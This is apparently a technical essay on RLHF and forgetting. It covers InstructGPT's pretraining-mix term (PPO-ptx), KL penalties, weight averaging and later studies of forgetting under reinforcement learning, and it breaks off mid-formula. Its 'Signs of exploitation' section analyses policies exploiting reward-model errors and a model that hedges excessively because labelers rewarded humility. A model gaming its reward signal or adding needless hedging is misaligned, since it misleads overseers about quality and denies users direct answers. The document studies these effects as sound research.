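The weights $\gamma = 27.8$ and $\beta = 0.02$ can't be compared directly because they multiply quantities with different units. As written, the objective contains the log-probability of a whole passage, which is a sum over its tokens. If an update makes every token of a 1,000-token passage 1% more probable, that sum rises by about 10, and the objective by nearly 280. By comparison, a 1-point difference in reward between two responses means a predicted 73% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring one. With a literal sum, reward would have had almost no influence on the policy, so the code very probably averaged over tokens. The same improvement would then add about 0.28 points.

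Ouyang and colleagues don't state how they averaged the losses, however. An implementation can average the pretraining loss within each passage or over the whole batch, and it can sum or average the PPO loss over the tokens of an answer. It can also take one average over the 512 passages or let them count eight times as much as the 64 answers. Each choice changes how much weight a coefficient of 27.8 gives the pretraining loss, in some cases by a factor of hundreds, so copying the number into code that averages differently doesn't reproduce the method. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), for instance, gives a coefficient of 0.5 for a term modeled on InstructGPT's, with about half as much pretraining data as PPO data, but the coefficients alone don't show how much weaker that term is.

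### Test scores with and without the text

The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models. Each prompt included solved examples before the question (a *few-shot* prompt). SQuADv2 and DROP prompts had four additional passages with their questions, while HellaSwag and translation prompts had 15 examples. SQuADv2 and DROP use F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. Translation uses BLEU, and HellaSwag uses the share of correct choices.

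| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.820 |

Plain PPO lost 17.8 points on SQuADv2, and adding pretraining gradients (PPO-ptx) recovered all of them. On DROP and translation, PPO-ptx recovered about three quarters of the loss. On HellaSwag, it outperformed GPT-3, including at the two smaller model sizes, 1.3 and 6 billion parameters.

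The model in the SFT column was trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs with no pretraining text mixed in. PPO started from a different model, so the difference between the SFT and PPO columns is not exactly the effect of reinforcement learning. Still, the SFT model had much more supervised training than PPO's initial policy and scored far higher than PPO on the first three tests, so reinforcement learning probably caused most of the drop on those tests.

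The comparison between PPO and PPO-ptx is cleaner, since both began from the same kind of initial policy. But the two final models may have been trained at different learning rates, because Ouyang and colleagues tried several and kept the models that labelers rated highest.

PPO lowered scores on only some benchmarks. It matched GPT-3 at classifying the sentiment of movie reviews (0.944 for both) and beat it on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another (0.711 versus 0.614). On SQuADv2, DROP and translation, the largest model lost more points after PPO than either of the smaller ones.

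Without solved examples in the prompt, the recovery was less complete. On SQuADv2, GPT-3 scored 64.30, PPO 43.68 and PPO-ptx 59.85, about 4.5 points below GPT-3. The gap on translation was similar, with GPT-3 at 38.92 and PPO-ptx at 34.28. On DROP, the pretraining text hardly helped. GPT-3 scored 27.53, PPO 13.08 and PPO-ptx 15.23.

Answer format may explain some of the DROP gap. For one sample question, about which age group in a city had the second most people, the reference answer is "25 to 44". A full sentence ending in those words would be correct, but it would get less than half the credit under F1. Solved examples, which demonstrate the short format, raised PPO-ptx's DROP score by 18 points and GPT-3's by 8. A few examples would probably not have helped PPO-ptx so much if it had lost the ability to reason about the passage. The few-shot scores are therefore a better guide to what the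 model could still do than the zero-shot scores, which reflect how it answered without examples.

Ouyang and colleagues chose $\gamma$ using SQuADv2 and DROP, so the good SQuADv2 score is partly a product of that tuning. They did not use translation to choose $\gamma$, which is a reason to trust the gain of 10 BLEU points more.

### Why a stronger KL penalty was not enough

PPO already had a term to keep the policy near its starting point, and raising that term's coefficient, $\beta$, would have been simpler than adding 2 million passages to training. Ouyang and colleagues tested raising $\beta$ on the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

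In the first experiment, raising $\gamma$ to 20 or more restored the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP. The validation reward, the reward model's score on held-out prompts, fell as $\gamma$ rose, but the drop was small at $\gamma = 27.8$, and that value worked for all three model sizes. Human ratings barely changed with $\gamma$.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" also tests setting the pretraining loss coefficient $\gamma$ to 0 and raising the KL coefficient $\beta$ instead, up to 2.0, which is 100 times the default. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the validation reward dropped sharply.

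The likely explanation is that the KL penalty is computed only on the customer prompts. About 46% of those prompts were requests for a piece of writing, and only 2.6% were questions about a supplied text, which is the task in SQuADv2. More than 96% of the data was in English. But the model uses the same weights for every task, so an update that improves a product description can also change how it processes French. Raising $\beta$ penalizes the new product description more heavily, even if it is what the labelers wanted, and preserves the model's French only indirectly, by reducing how much the weights change.

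Ouyang and colleagues used the original GPT-3 as the reference model in the $\beta$ experiments, and they report similar results when the reference is the initial policy, which had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. This rules out the simplest form of the objection that fine-tuning had already degraded the reference model, in which case a penalty that keeps the policy close to it could not reverse the degradation.

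More direct evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, added a KL penalty to it but measured the penalty on text resembling the original training data. In one experiment they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge, but adding the penalty almost eliminated this forgetting. The penalty worked about equally well whether the text came from another model's pretraining data or was generated by the model itself, prompted only with the marker that begins a document.

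A KL penalty can preserve old skills if it covers the text where those skills appear. Marek and colleagues' penalty also differs from PPO's KL penalty because it averages over the frozen model's predictions, not the new policy's. It is closer to PPO-ptx than to PPO's KL penalty. When the frozen model generates the text, the penalty has the same average gradient as a plain next-token loss.

They also found that, in one case, the next-token loss on the other model's pretraining data made Llama forget more than fine-tuning with no protection at all, possibly because Llama then had to learn a second new distribution on top of Verilog. OpenAI could avoid this problem because it had GPT-3's original data. This kind of protection also needs some spare capacity in the model. In a 6-million-parameter model that had already trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, even the KL penalty could only trade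 performance in Spanish, the new language, against performance in English, the old one.

*RL's Razor* (2025), the source of the forgetting experiments that Lambert cites, seems to suggest the opposite. If the KL divergence *on the new task* predicts forgetting regardless of the training algorithm, then a high $\beta$ should reduce forgetting, because it limits that divergence.

A higher $\beta$ may have partly repaired the scores. Ouyang and colleagues found that it did not *fully* repair them, and they plotted the scores against $\beta$ without giving the divergence each value produced. Divergence on the new task may be a good measure of forgetting only while nothing in the objective refers to the old tasks, because it then reflects how far the weights have moved overall. Once pretraining text is in the batch, the policy can change a lot on customer prompts and little on French, so divergence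 on customer prompts no longer determines how well the policy does on French.

### Longer runs, more text and larger steps

The recovery did not last with longer training. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model for 512,000 episodes, twice the usual number, with three random seeds. It did better than GPT-3 on both SQuADv2 and DROP early in training, but had fallen slightly below GPT-3 on both by the end. At this strength, the pretraining term seems to slow forgetting but not prevent it, so the good results in the table depend partly on stopping at 256,000 episodes. Stopping there had no downside at this size, since longer training did not improve the model.

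The amount of pretraining text also mattered, even with $\gamma$ held constant. With four passages per answer, the loss on pretraining text often kept rising during training, so the policy was still getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Using 32 gave better human ratings in preliminary experiments but made training take several times as long, so InstructGPT used eight as a compromise. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) likewise calls for much more pretraining data than PPO data.

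If the code averaged over passages, the expected gradient was the same at every ratio and only the noise differed. A noisy estimate apparently allows some forgetting. Marek and colleagues suggest that some of the noise arises because a next-token loss counts only the word that happens to follow as correct, while a KL penalty on the same text uses the frozen model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary. Such a penalty might have needed fewer passages, but Ouyang and colleagues tried the KL penalty only on customer prompts.

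Adding pretraining text also made training more stable. In tests of the two smaller models with peak learning rates from $2.55 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2.55 \times 10^{-5}$, every run without pretraining text diverged at rates above $8.05 \times 10^{-6}$. PPO-ptx, which includes the text, was less sensitive to the learning rate.

This may simply be a result of the optimizer. InstructGPT was trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so the length of a step depends mostly on the learning rate. Adding a large second gradient then leaves the step about as long as before but reduces the reward's share of it, which effectively lowers the learning rate for the reward.

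Ouyang and colleagues published human ratings for different learning rates but no benchmark scores, so their results don't directly show whether slower reinforcement learning alone would have preserved the scores. Slower learning can hardly be the full explanation, though. At best, it would have kept the HellaSwag score near GPT-3's, and PPO-ptx scored higher than that. The validation reward also didn't fall much at the chosen $\gamma$, although a larger drop would be expected if the pretraining text had mainly slowed the policy's learning.

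### What else came back with the text

Pretraining text contains common misconceptions as well as reading comprehension and French, and training on it raises the probability of those misconceptions along with everything else.

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that invite false answers people often repeat. The table gives the share of answers that an automatic judge marked true.

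| Model size (parameters) | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.312 | 0.546 | 0.297 |
| 6 billion | 0.220 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| 175 billion | 0.284 | 0.755 | 0.712 |

At the smallest size, the pretraining term eliminated the entire gain from RLHF and left the model slightly below GPT-3. At the largest size, it removed about 4 points of a 47-point gain. The reduction could be much larger with a different prompt. When the prompt also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, the 175-billion-parameter model scored 0.944 with PPO and 0.610 with PPO-ptx.

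These numbers need some caution because the automatic judge overstated the gains of the PPO models, an issue that Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out. Part of the drop from PPO to PPO-ptx could therefore come from inflated PPO scores. But human raters agreed with the judge about the worst case, the smallest PPO-ptx model. Ouyang and colleagues report that it did slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size, the one exception to the general improvement over GPT-3.

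The added term brought PPO's score on the CrowS-Pairs bias test back to about GPT-3's level when the prompt had no instruction. The test has 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ in the person described, for instance whether Carl or Jerome "was an especially hard worker". The score is the entropy of the model's choice between the two, where 1 means no preference. With the bare sentences, the largest GPT-3 scored 0.410, PPO 0.326 and PPO-ptx 0.413. The smaller PPO-ptx models also scored within 0.004 of GPT-3. When an instruction asked for polite and unbiased text, GPT-3 scored 0.362, PPO 0.270 and PPO-ptx 0.243.

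PPO-ptx was almost indistinguishable from GPT-3 on the bare sentences and resembled PPO when given an instruction. A bare sentence looks like the web text that the pretraining term trains on directly, while an instruction looks like a customer prompt, where the reward applies. The pattern is less clear on Winogender, a test of gender and occupations, where the largest PPO-ptx model with the same instruction fell between GPT-3 and PPO. Automatic toxicity scores follow the pattern, although the differences are small. Without an instruction, PPO-ptx was at GPT-3's level at every size, and with a request to be respectful, the largest PPO-ptx model was less toxic than GPT-3.

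Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining data can bring back unwanted behavior, and suggest filtering toxic passages out of the data or adding synthetic instructions to it. Filtering for toxicity would not remove the claim about coughing, because that claim isn't toxic.

Adding the pretraining term to PPO (PPO-ptx) hardly changed labelers' preferences on prompts written for InstructGPT models. On prompts written for the original GPT-3, PPO-ptx did slightly worse than PPO at the larger model sizes.

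### Signs of exploitation

Ouyang and colleagues designed the pretraining term to repair benchmark scores, and their experiments test well whether it does. They didn't set out to test whether the term curbs reward exploitation, but a few of their results are relevant to that question.

Raising $\gamma$ lowered the validation reward while human ratings stayed flat. The lost reward may have come from exploiting the reward model, in which case losing it would not make the outputs worse for labelers. Alternatively, the change may have been too small for labelers to notice. They agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a small difference in quality could easily be lost in the noise.

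The second result is less favorable, because the pretraining text could not replace the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues kept the text in place, varied $\beta$, and asked labelers to rate the resulting models. Ratings were best at a $\beta$ of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. A policy with $\beta = 0$ can exploit the reward model's errors on customer prompts as long as it still predicts web pages well, and the CrowS-Pairs scores suggest that a model can keep the two kinds of behavior separate. But Ouyang and colleagues don't describe the answers this policy gave, so unstable training could also have caused its poor ratings.

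The third piece of evidence is that the finished model still hedged too much. Asked what happens if one fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model replied that nobody can accurately predict it, listed factors that might matter and offered several possible outcomes, even though the pumpkin would most likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happens partly because they told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, so labelers preferred answers that hedged and the reward model learned that preference. The pretraining term didn't change the reward for hedging. Ouyang and colleagues didn't count how often PPO and PPO-ptx hedged, so the term may have reduced hedging somewhat, or not at all.

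Hedging also shows a weakness in treating labelers' preferences as the true reward. If labelers like an answer for the wrong reason, the reward model learns their mistake, and asking them again will not reveal it. The final evaluation was a little more independent than asking the same labelers the same question again. Labelers prioritized helpfulness when producing the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness when judging the finished models, and a separate group who had produced no training data gave similar rankings. However, that second group came from the same vendors, and neither group wrote the prompts used in the evaluation.

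The recovered benchmarks can't show whether exploitation changed either. SQuADv2 has a reference answer for each question and HellaSwag has a fixed set of choices, while about 57% of the customer prompts called for open-ended writing or brainstorming. A model can find the right phrase in a paragraph and still pad or hedge its answer to a customer. To detect a change in exploitation, one would have to track the reward model's score and an independent judgment of quality throughout two training runs, one with the pretraining text and one without. Ouyang and colleagues compared finished models selected for their high human ratings.

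## Whether later models needed pretraining data during reinforcement learning

PPO-ptx restored capabilities that one family of models had lost during RLHF. Other developers had reason to adopt it only if their own models lost as much, and the first reports after InstructGPT differed on whether they did.

### The term after InstructGPT

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's models with PPO and a KL penalty but without pretraining gradients. Their smallest models got worse at standard tests, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did about as well as before when the prompt contained solved examples, and better when it didn't. Scale alone can't explain why the performance of OpenAI's models declined, because InstructGPT's largest model lost more than the smaller ones on reading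 comprehension and translation. The choice of tests may matter more, since Anthropic's were mostly multiple-choice questions and included no translation.

Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report*, which covers models of up to 14 billion parameters, says that with Qwen's reward model, the KL penalty was enough to prevent the alignment tax on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. The developers limited this finding to benchmarks outside code and math. They also warned that too large a pretraining weight keeps the policy from learning to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, while too small a weight hardly reduces the tax. They gave no scores for these comparisons.

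Two other teams kept the term. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, developed PPO-max, a more stable variant of PPO, on 7-billion-parameter models. After PPO, their Chinese model scored lower on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and mixing in pretraining text reduced the drop. InternLM2's developers used the term in 2024 for models of up to 20 billion parameters but published no run without it. Of these four teams, only Zheng and colleagues showed scores with and without the text, and only on one benchmark. In 2025, Kimi K2's developers used the name "PTX" for a loss that trains on hand-picked examples instead of raw pretraining text.

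### Averaging weights instead of replaying text

Few people outside a model's developer have its pretraining data. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) chose OpenLLaMA-3B partly because its pretraining data is public, which let them compare replaying that data with methods that don't need it.

The main experiments used rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead of PPO. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and supervised training makes that answer more likely. The updated model then writes new answers. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation scores fell steadily, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

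Lin and colleagues tried these remedies:

- stopping the training early
- penalizing the distance between the new and old weights
- training only small matrices added to the weights (LoRA)
- penalizing differences between the new and old models' outputs
- keeping a moving average of the weights during training
- averaging the weights from before and after RLHF

They varied the strength of each remedy and plotted the reward against scores on the old tests. Every remedy reduced the tax, and every one also cost some reward. Averaging the weights before and after gave nearly the best trade-off throughout, with more ability retained at the same reward. The averaged model has weights

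$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

where $\theta_0$ are the weights before RLHF and $\theta$ those after it. At $\alpha = 0.5$, every weight lies halfway between its old and new value. This is also cheap, since a developer can try any number of values of $\alpha$ after a single training run, whereas each new penalty strength needs a run of its own.

Lin and colleagues use a simplified model of classification to explain why averaging two networks can work. Two classifiers each rely on a set of features, and each feature fails with some probability. If their tasks are similar, features learned for one are also useful for the other, so the averaged classifier draws on a larger set and suffers less when a few of them fail. Averaging has no such benefit when the tasks are unrelated. In a language model, shared features such as representations of words are most likely to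 be in the lower layers. Averaging only those layers raised both the reward and the scores on old tasks, as the theory predicts. The researchers then gave different parts of the network their own values of $\alpha$, which further improved the trade-off between the two.

Replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. But that text was only about 0.01% of the pretraining corpus, and four passages per answer had often been too few for InstructGPT as well. The result is therefore stronger evidence against small amounts of replay than against PPO-ptx as OpenAI ran it.

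*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after a training stage and found that merging weights did not reliably reduce forgetting.

### The claim that on-policy training forgets little

In 2025, several research groups questioned whether models forget much during reinforcement learning. This training is *on-policy*, meaning the model learns from responses it has just written, and the groups argued that this alone protects most of what the model already knows.

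In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions or tool use. They tried dozens of settings with SFT and with GRPO, without a KL penalty, and tested the model's existing abilities on six benchmarks, including HellaSwag and a set of programming problems. Under GRPO, scores on these benchmarks barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. SFT reached similar accuracy only by losing existing abilities, most steeply in math.

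The $R^2$ of 0.96 that Lambert cites between drift and forgetting comes from a toy experiment in which a three-layer network learned to tell odd digits from even ones and got worse at recognizing clothing. In the language models, the $R^2$ was 0.71, still well above the 0.34 to 0.58 for weight changes in the toy network.

One question illustrates their explanation. Suppose the old model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Discarding the wrong answers leaves A at 75% and B at 25%. The KL divergence of this new policy from the old one is $\log 2.5 \approx 0.92$, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. Training on demonstrations that always use B would instead move the policy toward a divergence of $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. Policy-gradient training reweights the model's own answers, so it tends toward the solution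 closer to the old policy, while SFT moves the policy toward the demonstrations even if they are far from it. The formal proof assumes that any mixture of two available policies is also available, which is generally untrue of neural networks.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic game (Countdown), then measured the average drop on the other tasks as well as a math test and two safety tests. The table gives the drops in percentage points for the larger models, and a negative drop is an improvement.

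| Model and training task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

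Removing the KL penalty hardly changed these trade-offs, except for Llama on IFEval. Models trained with a simpler policy-gradient method, which does not compare each response with its group's average, learned less but forgot about as little. Chen and colleagues conclude that the on-policy data explains the low forgetting.

Another result from Chen and colleagues fits poorly with *RL's Razor*. They trained models by SFT on correct answers that the original model had written, which is the distribution that the KL argument identifies as closest. The models still forgot far more than under GRPO. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting, so a nearby target isn't enough to prevent forgetting if the model trains repeatedly on a fixed sample from it. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth of the default also reduced forgetting, but the model then did not reach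 the same accuracy on the new task. Chen and colleagues also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting does not always hold in their experiments.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, chose a task on which the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes both images and text, scored 0% before training. They cut photographs into nine pieces, shuffled them, and trained the models to give the correct order. After 27,360 steps of GRPO, the models solved 66% and 75% of the test puzzles, respectively. No benchmark scored out of 100 fell by more than about 2 points.

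SFT needed only a few hundred to a few thousand steps, but how much it damaged the model's other abilities depended heavily on the training text. On RefCOCO, which asks the model to locate a described object, the smaller model scored 88.8 before SFT. It scored 6.1 after SFT on bare puzzle solutions, 74.2 after SFT on reasoning written by GPT-4o, and 84.6 after SFT on correct reasoning collected during the GRPO run. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model already assigned moderate probability to the reasoning from the GRPO run, so learning it interfered less with other abilities.

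There is also some evidence from inside the network. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares the two methods on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to answer science questions. It reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of the attention heads' original function but adapted to the new task more slowly.

### Models that did forget

Other experiments did find that reinforcement learning weakened some abilities, mostly in models that process images. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on visual reasoning problems without a KL penalty. The model's score fell from 65.1 to 57.6 on LISA, a test of outlining described objects in an image, and by about 1 point on a test of reading text in images. Its scores on the other seven benchmarks improved, some by more than 10 points.

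They also tested reasoning models from other developers. One of these, Vision-R1-7B, scored 0.00 on questions about diagrams, while the original Qwen model scored 67.6. A score of exactly zero looks more like a mismatch in answer format than an inability to interpret diagrams.

Luo, Wang and colleagues argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) that the optimistic studies used tasks that were too familiar or too narrow. Models may have seen old public datasets during pretraining, which would make related abilities easier to retain. The team assembled five recent visual reasoning tasks, including medical images, navigation and financial charts, and trained Qwen3-VL models on them one after another.

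The 4-billion-parameter model learned five tasks in sequence with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that compares the probabilities of whole responses. Its scores right after learning each task averaged 70.1%, but by the end of the sequence its average over the five tasks was 55.9%. Its average on 11 general benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 50.9 with GSPO and to 53.1 with ordinary GRPO.

Luo and colleagues blame the place where the KL penalty applies. They prove that the change in expected reward on an old task is at most

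$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}_{\text{KL}}}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum response length and $\bar{D}_{\text{KL}}$ the average divergence per token, measured on responses that the old policy would write to the *old* task's prompts. The usual penalty covers only the new task's prompts, as in InstructGPT, so it gives no such guarantee. As a practical guarantee, the bound is very loose: with responses of 1,000 tokens and rewards from 0 to 1, limiting the loss to 0.1 requires an average divergence of at most 0.00002 per token.

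Training on a single task can also severely damage other abilities. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three of the same tasks but trained on only one at a time, for 600 steps. After GRPO on medical questions, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL lost 67% of its original score on CountBenchQA, which asks how many objects are in a picture. Its reasoning was still fluent but no longer matched the image. The model counted objects that weren't there, jumped to an answer or failed to check it. Science and reasoning scores rose in the same runs, so the overall average barely changed.

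Averages can hide losses within a single benchmark as well, since learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another. Harmon and colleagues therefore counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it. They subtracted the number of such changes expected from guessing,

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

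where $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after, and $k$ is the number of answer options. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions stays at 70%, but 10% of the questions change from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. Guessing accounts for 3 points, which leaves 7% of the questions forgotten behind an unchanged average.

Harmon and colleagues found that reasoning training that started from base models generally caused less than 10% forgetting and brought gains in math and logic. Losses were larger for factual knowledge, and exceeded 20% for questions about culture. Larger models tended to forget less in several kinds of training. But the study grouped reinforcement learning with SFT, so its results can't be used to tell whether on-policy data protects a model from forgetting.

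### What the studies actually disagree about

| Study | Model | Reinforcement learning on | Effect on earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RL's Razor* | Text, 3B | Math, chemistry or tool use | Average nearly unchanged |
| Chen and colleagues | Text, 7B and 8B | One of three tasks | Average drop of 3.4 points at most |
| Zhang and colleagues | Images and text, 3B and 7B | Jigsaw puzzles | No drop above about 2 points |
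| Phan and colleagues | Images and text, 7B | Visual reasoning | Two of nine benchmarks fell, one by 7.6 points |
| Luo and colleagues | Images and text, 4B | Five tasks in sequence | Average fell by 6.4 to 8.6 points |
| Kumar and colleagues | Images and text, 2B to 8B | One of three tasks | Counting score fell by 67% in the worst run |

Much of the dispute comes from conflating two claims. The newer results still support the claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, SFT reduced the average on general benchmarks to 44.9, well below either reinforcement-learning method, and Kumar and colleagues call SFT the most destructive method they tested. But the newer results contradict the stronger claim that a model trained on-policy will keep its old abilities without help.

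Model size doesn't explain the difference between the two groups, since all six studies used models of at most 8 billion parameters. Training length doesn't explain it either, because thousands of steps on jigsaw puzzles did far less damage than 600 steps on medical questions. The jigsaw models started at 0%, so training on an unfamiliar task isn't enough to cause forgetting.

Image input appears to increase forgetting, since the four text-only models that Kumar and colleagues also trained forgot far less than the ones that take images. This could reconcile their results with the first two rows of the table, but the jigsaw models took images too and still forgot little. Zhang and colleagues trained those models more gently, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a KL coefficient of 0.04. Kumar and colleagues used KL coefficients of 0.01 or less and, in their tests on other model families,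 a learning rate five times as high. Marek and colleagues found that lower learning rates reduce forgetting in supervised fine-tuning but require more steps, which fits the jigsaw runs, since they were slow and caused little forgetting. Nobody has varied these settings on the same task to check whether they explain the difference.

The answer also depends on which abilities a study tests and whether it reports them separately. *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* mainly measure forgetting with an average, which could hide a loss in one area if scores rose in others. Zhang and colleagues published every benchmark score, so a collapse on any one of them would be visible.

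The results also vary widely between models. On medical questions, GRPO lowered the score on the worst-affected benchmark by 57% in InternVL3.5-1B but by only 13% in Gemma 4 E2B. Adding a KL penalty reduced the drop to 26% in InternVL3.5-1B but increased it to 53% in Gemma 4 E2B. These were mostly single runs, so part of the variation may be due to chance.

The 2025 results are also weak evidence that classic RLHF can do without pretraining text, because the reinforcement-learning runs mainly used rewards that a program could check, whereas InstructGPT learned from a reward model. InstructGPT's PPO was on-policy and had a KL penalty, but it still caused forgetting without the pretraining loss that PPO-ptx added. The type of reward may explain the difference. A right-or-wrong reward stops changing the policy once all the answers in a GRPO group are correct. A reward model can always score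 one acceptable answer a little higher than another, so the policy keeps changing.

### Protection without pretraining text

It is unclear how common PPO-ptx still is. Kumar and colleagues describe mixing pretraining or instruction data into policy updates as "widely deployed in practice", but they cite only InstructGPT for this claim.

One alternative is to use a wider range of tasks and rewards in reinforcement learning. Phan and colleagues noticed that MiMo-VL-7B-RL scored close to its SFT version on tests outside reasoning, unlike several other released models. They suspect this is because its developers trained on many kinds of tasks and rewards at once. If so, the policy keeps getting rewarded for an ability and doesn't need old text to maintain it.

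RECAP, the method that Phan and colleagues propose, follows this idea. It adds general tasks to the reasoning problems, such as locating objects, which a program can score, and reading text in images, which the model learns with a supervised loss. The method then adjusts the weight $\lambda_k$ of each of the $K$ objectives during training:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{K\,e^{(c_k+i_k)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{(c_j+i_j)/T}}$$

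Here $c_k$ is the objective's average loss over the previous window of training steps divided by its average over the current window, $i_k$ measures how much the loss fluctuates, and $T = 5$. An easy objective, such as using the required answer format, soon stops improving, and weight shifts from it to harder objectives.

With RECAP, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 67.2 on LISA, above its original 65.1, and did about as well on math as the model trained only on reasoning. Mixing the tasks with equal weights preserved LISA at 65.2 but reduced MathVerse, a visual math test, from 40.7 to 36.1. Reweighting made a surprisingly large difference. Late in training, $c_k$ is close to 1 for many objectives and $i_k$ reaches only about 0.3, so a noisy objective gets just 6% more weight than a stable one. The benefit may come from larger differences early in training, or partly from chance. The replayed tasks also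 closely resembled some of the tests. RECAP is therefore good protection for abilities that the developers thought to include, but these results are weaker evidence that it protects others.

Kumar and colleagues tried to avoid choosing abilities at all. Their method, content-free anchoring (CFA), uses 1,280 sequences of 2,048 random tokens. Before training, the frozen model predicts the next token at every position. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the policy from changing those predictions:

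$$\left\lVert \mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_\theta}[\phi(v)] - \mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\phi(v)] \right\rVert^2$$

where $\phi(v)$ is the model's own numerical representation of token $v$. Similar words have similar representations, so replacing one with another costs little. The penalty counts most where the frozen model hesitates between a few plausible tokens.

With this penalty, no benchmark score fell by more than 9.1% of its original value across three sizes of Qwen3-VL and three tasks. With every other method that Kumar and colleagues tested on the full set, including GRPO with a KL penalty, at least one score fell by 36% or more. The random sequences protected visual abilities even though they contained no images. With enough sequences, they worked at least as well as a curated set of real images and questions. In further tests, the curated set, which covered reading text in images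 but not understanding diagrams, preserved only the first ability.

The likely reason is that abilities share weights. Holding the predictions steady on arbitrary input restricts many of the changes that would damage a picture-counting ability. Kumar and colleagues also derive a limit to this protection. When an old ability conflicts directly with the new task, protecting it requires relevant examples, not just random text.

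PPO-ptx could not use such sequences, because its next-token loss would train the policy to predict noise. CFA can, because it uses them only as inputs for comparing the policy with its frozen copy. Marek and colleagues' penalty on self-generated text works on the same principle. Both results suggest that protecting old abilities doesn't require the original pretraining data, though Marek and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, and the CFA experiments did not include PPO-ptx as a baseline.

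## Supervised losses on demonstrations during reinforcement learning

Losses on pretraining text and random tokens help protect abilities that the reinforcement-learning prompts don't exercise. A supervised loss on demonstrations, which are complete responses written by people or by a stronger model, can also cover the reinforcement-learning prompts themselves. It can therefore teach the policy something new as well as preserve what it knows. Developers of chat models have used it to keep RLHF from weakening what the model learned in SFT, and researchers working on math reasoning have used it to help the policy with problems it can't yet solve.

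### The joint objective and its gradient

Leaving out the KL penalty and clipping, the policy maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*) \sim D_{\text{demo}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\right]$$

where $y^*$ is the demonstrated response and $\lambda$ the weight of the added term. The gradient is

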